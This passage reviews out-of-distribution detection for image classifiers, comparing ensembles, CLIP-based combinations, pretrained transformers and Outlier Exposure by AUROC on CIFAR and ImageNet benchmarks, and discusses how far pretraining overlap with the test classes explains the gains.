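The combination also scored higher on the standard near and far groups. On CIFAR-100, with entropy as the score, it reached 85.4% near and 89.5% far, against 82.6% and 80.6% for the standard five-member ensemble of Dereka and colleagues. With a larger version of CLIP, it reached 90.1% and 92.8%. On ImageNet-1K, a combination with a ResNet-50 and the smaller CLIP scored 93.5% on far sets, compared with 85.2% for the ResNet-50's own top probability. On near sets, the difference was only 76.3% against 76.0%. The near average includes SSB-hard, where recognising known objects better can lower a detector's score.

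Combining different members can improve detection without CLIP. On ImageNet-1K, an ensemble of a ResNet-18, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer had an average AUROC of 84.0%, compared with 84.1% for a ResNet-18 combined with the linear probe and zero-shot CLIP. However, the three networks have about ten times as many weights to train as the combination with CLIP. On textures, three ResNet-18 networks scored 83.3% and the combination with CLIP scored 88.0%, but the linear probe alone scored 88.7%. The quality of CLIP's features therefore explains the gain on textures better than the variety of the members does.

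### Whether pretraining has already covered the new classes

Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show how well pretrained networks can detect out-of-distribution inputs without an ensemble. They took networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, fine-tuned them on CIFAR-100 and tested whether the networks could detect CIFAR-10 images.

| Pretrained network | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 (%) | AUROC, top probability (%) | AUROC, Mahalanobis (%) |
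|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, pretrained with labels | 91.0 | 91.9 | 95.5 |
| The same, with shorter fine-tuning | 88.7 | 88.8 | 93.1 |
| Vision transformer, pretrained without labels | 89.0 | 81.3 | 88.8 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained with labels | 87.0 | 81.2 | 81.7 |

The best of these near-OOD scores is far above the 83% of a standard ensemble and close to human performance, which Fort and colleagues estimated at 96% by doing an easier version of the task themselves. Their detectors reached about 98% or more on far-OOD sets such as house numbers and textures.

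However, ImageNet-21K includes the classes of both CIFAR datasets, so the "new" classes were not new to these networks. Two transformers with nearly equal accuracy give some idea of how much the labels matter: the one pretrained without labels had an AUROC 7.6 points lower using the top probability and 4.3 points lower using the Mahalanobis distance. Its top probability did barely better than that of an ordinary network trained only on CIFAR-100, which scores about 80%.

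This comparison removes the labels but keeps the pictures, so the transformer may still have learned features of the new classes. Exposure to those classes isn't enough for a high score, though. The ResNet-50 learned from the same labels and scored much lower, so the network's design and the way it learns must matter too.

Țifrea and colleagues tested a smaller pretrained transformer on data less like ImageNet. They reported the best of three detection scores for each dataset, which favours the transformer. When half of the CIFAR-10 classes were treated as new, the transformer scored 97% and their standard ensemble of small networks scored 80%. On house numbers with unseen digits, the transformer scored 89% and the ensemble 92%. On two collections of chest X-rays with unseen diseases, the transformer scored 54%, little better than guessing.

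Pretrained features seem to separate new classes well only when those classes resemble the pretraining data. If so, CLIP or a pretrained transformer may be a good choice when the unknown inputs will be everyday objects, but its benchmark results would be weak evidence of how well it detects a new disease or a fault in an unusual machine.

### Training every member on known outliers

For each example outlier, Outlier Exposure adds the training loss

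$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log p_k,$$

which is lowest when the network gives all K classes the same probability. Dereka and colleagues multiplied this loss by 0.5, trained five such networks and averaged their predictions.

A high AUROC leaves less room for improvement, so it is fairer to compare training methods by the share of wrongly ordered pairs (100% minus the AUROC) that ensembling removes. The last column gives this share for ordinary training, comparing a standard five-member ensemble with the single networks in OpenOOD v1.5.

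| Outlier Exposure (AUROC, %) | One network | Five networks | Errors removed | Errors removed, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 near | 94.82 | 96.23 | 27% | 25% |
| CIFAR-10 far | 96.00 | 97.45 | 36% | 30% |
| CIFAR-100 near | 88.30 | 89.61 | 11% | 12% |
| CIFAR-100 far | 81.41 | 84.53 | 17% | 13% |

Ensembling removed a similar share of errors with and without known outliers, and somewhat more on far sets than on near ones.

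Known outliers probably make each member a better detector, and averaging then reduces the members' separate errors. Greater disagreement is an unlikely explanation for these gains, because the outlier loss pushes every member towards equal probabilities for all classes, and when all members give that answer their MI is zero. When Dereka and colleagues also added SDDE's saliency loss to the five networks, the near-OOD scores changed by less than 0.1 points. The largest far-OOD gain, 0.9 points on CIFAR-100, was well within the variation between runs.

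How much the outliers help depends on their content. On CIFAR-100, where the outlier collection resembles one of the near sets, Outlier Exposure raised one network's AUROC by eight points on near sets but less than four on far sets.

Țifrea and colleagues used a different outlier collection and found smaller benefits. A single network trained with outliers scored 82% on new CIFAR-10 classes, slightly above their standard ensemble's 80%. It scored below the ensemble on new CIFAR-100 classes (74% versus 78%) and on unseen digits (85% versus 92%).

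Outliers from the new classes themselves help much more. Fort and colleagues trained a small classifier on features from their pretrained transformer, adding the ten CIFAR-10 classes to the 100 known ones. They scored each image's familiarity as the total probability the classifier gave the 100 known classes. One example of each new class raised the AUROC to 98.7%, and ten raised it to 99.5%. But the OOD test images came from the same ten classes, so the detector only had to recognise classes it already had labelled examples of.
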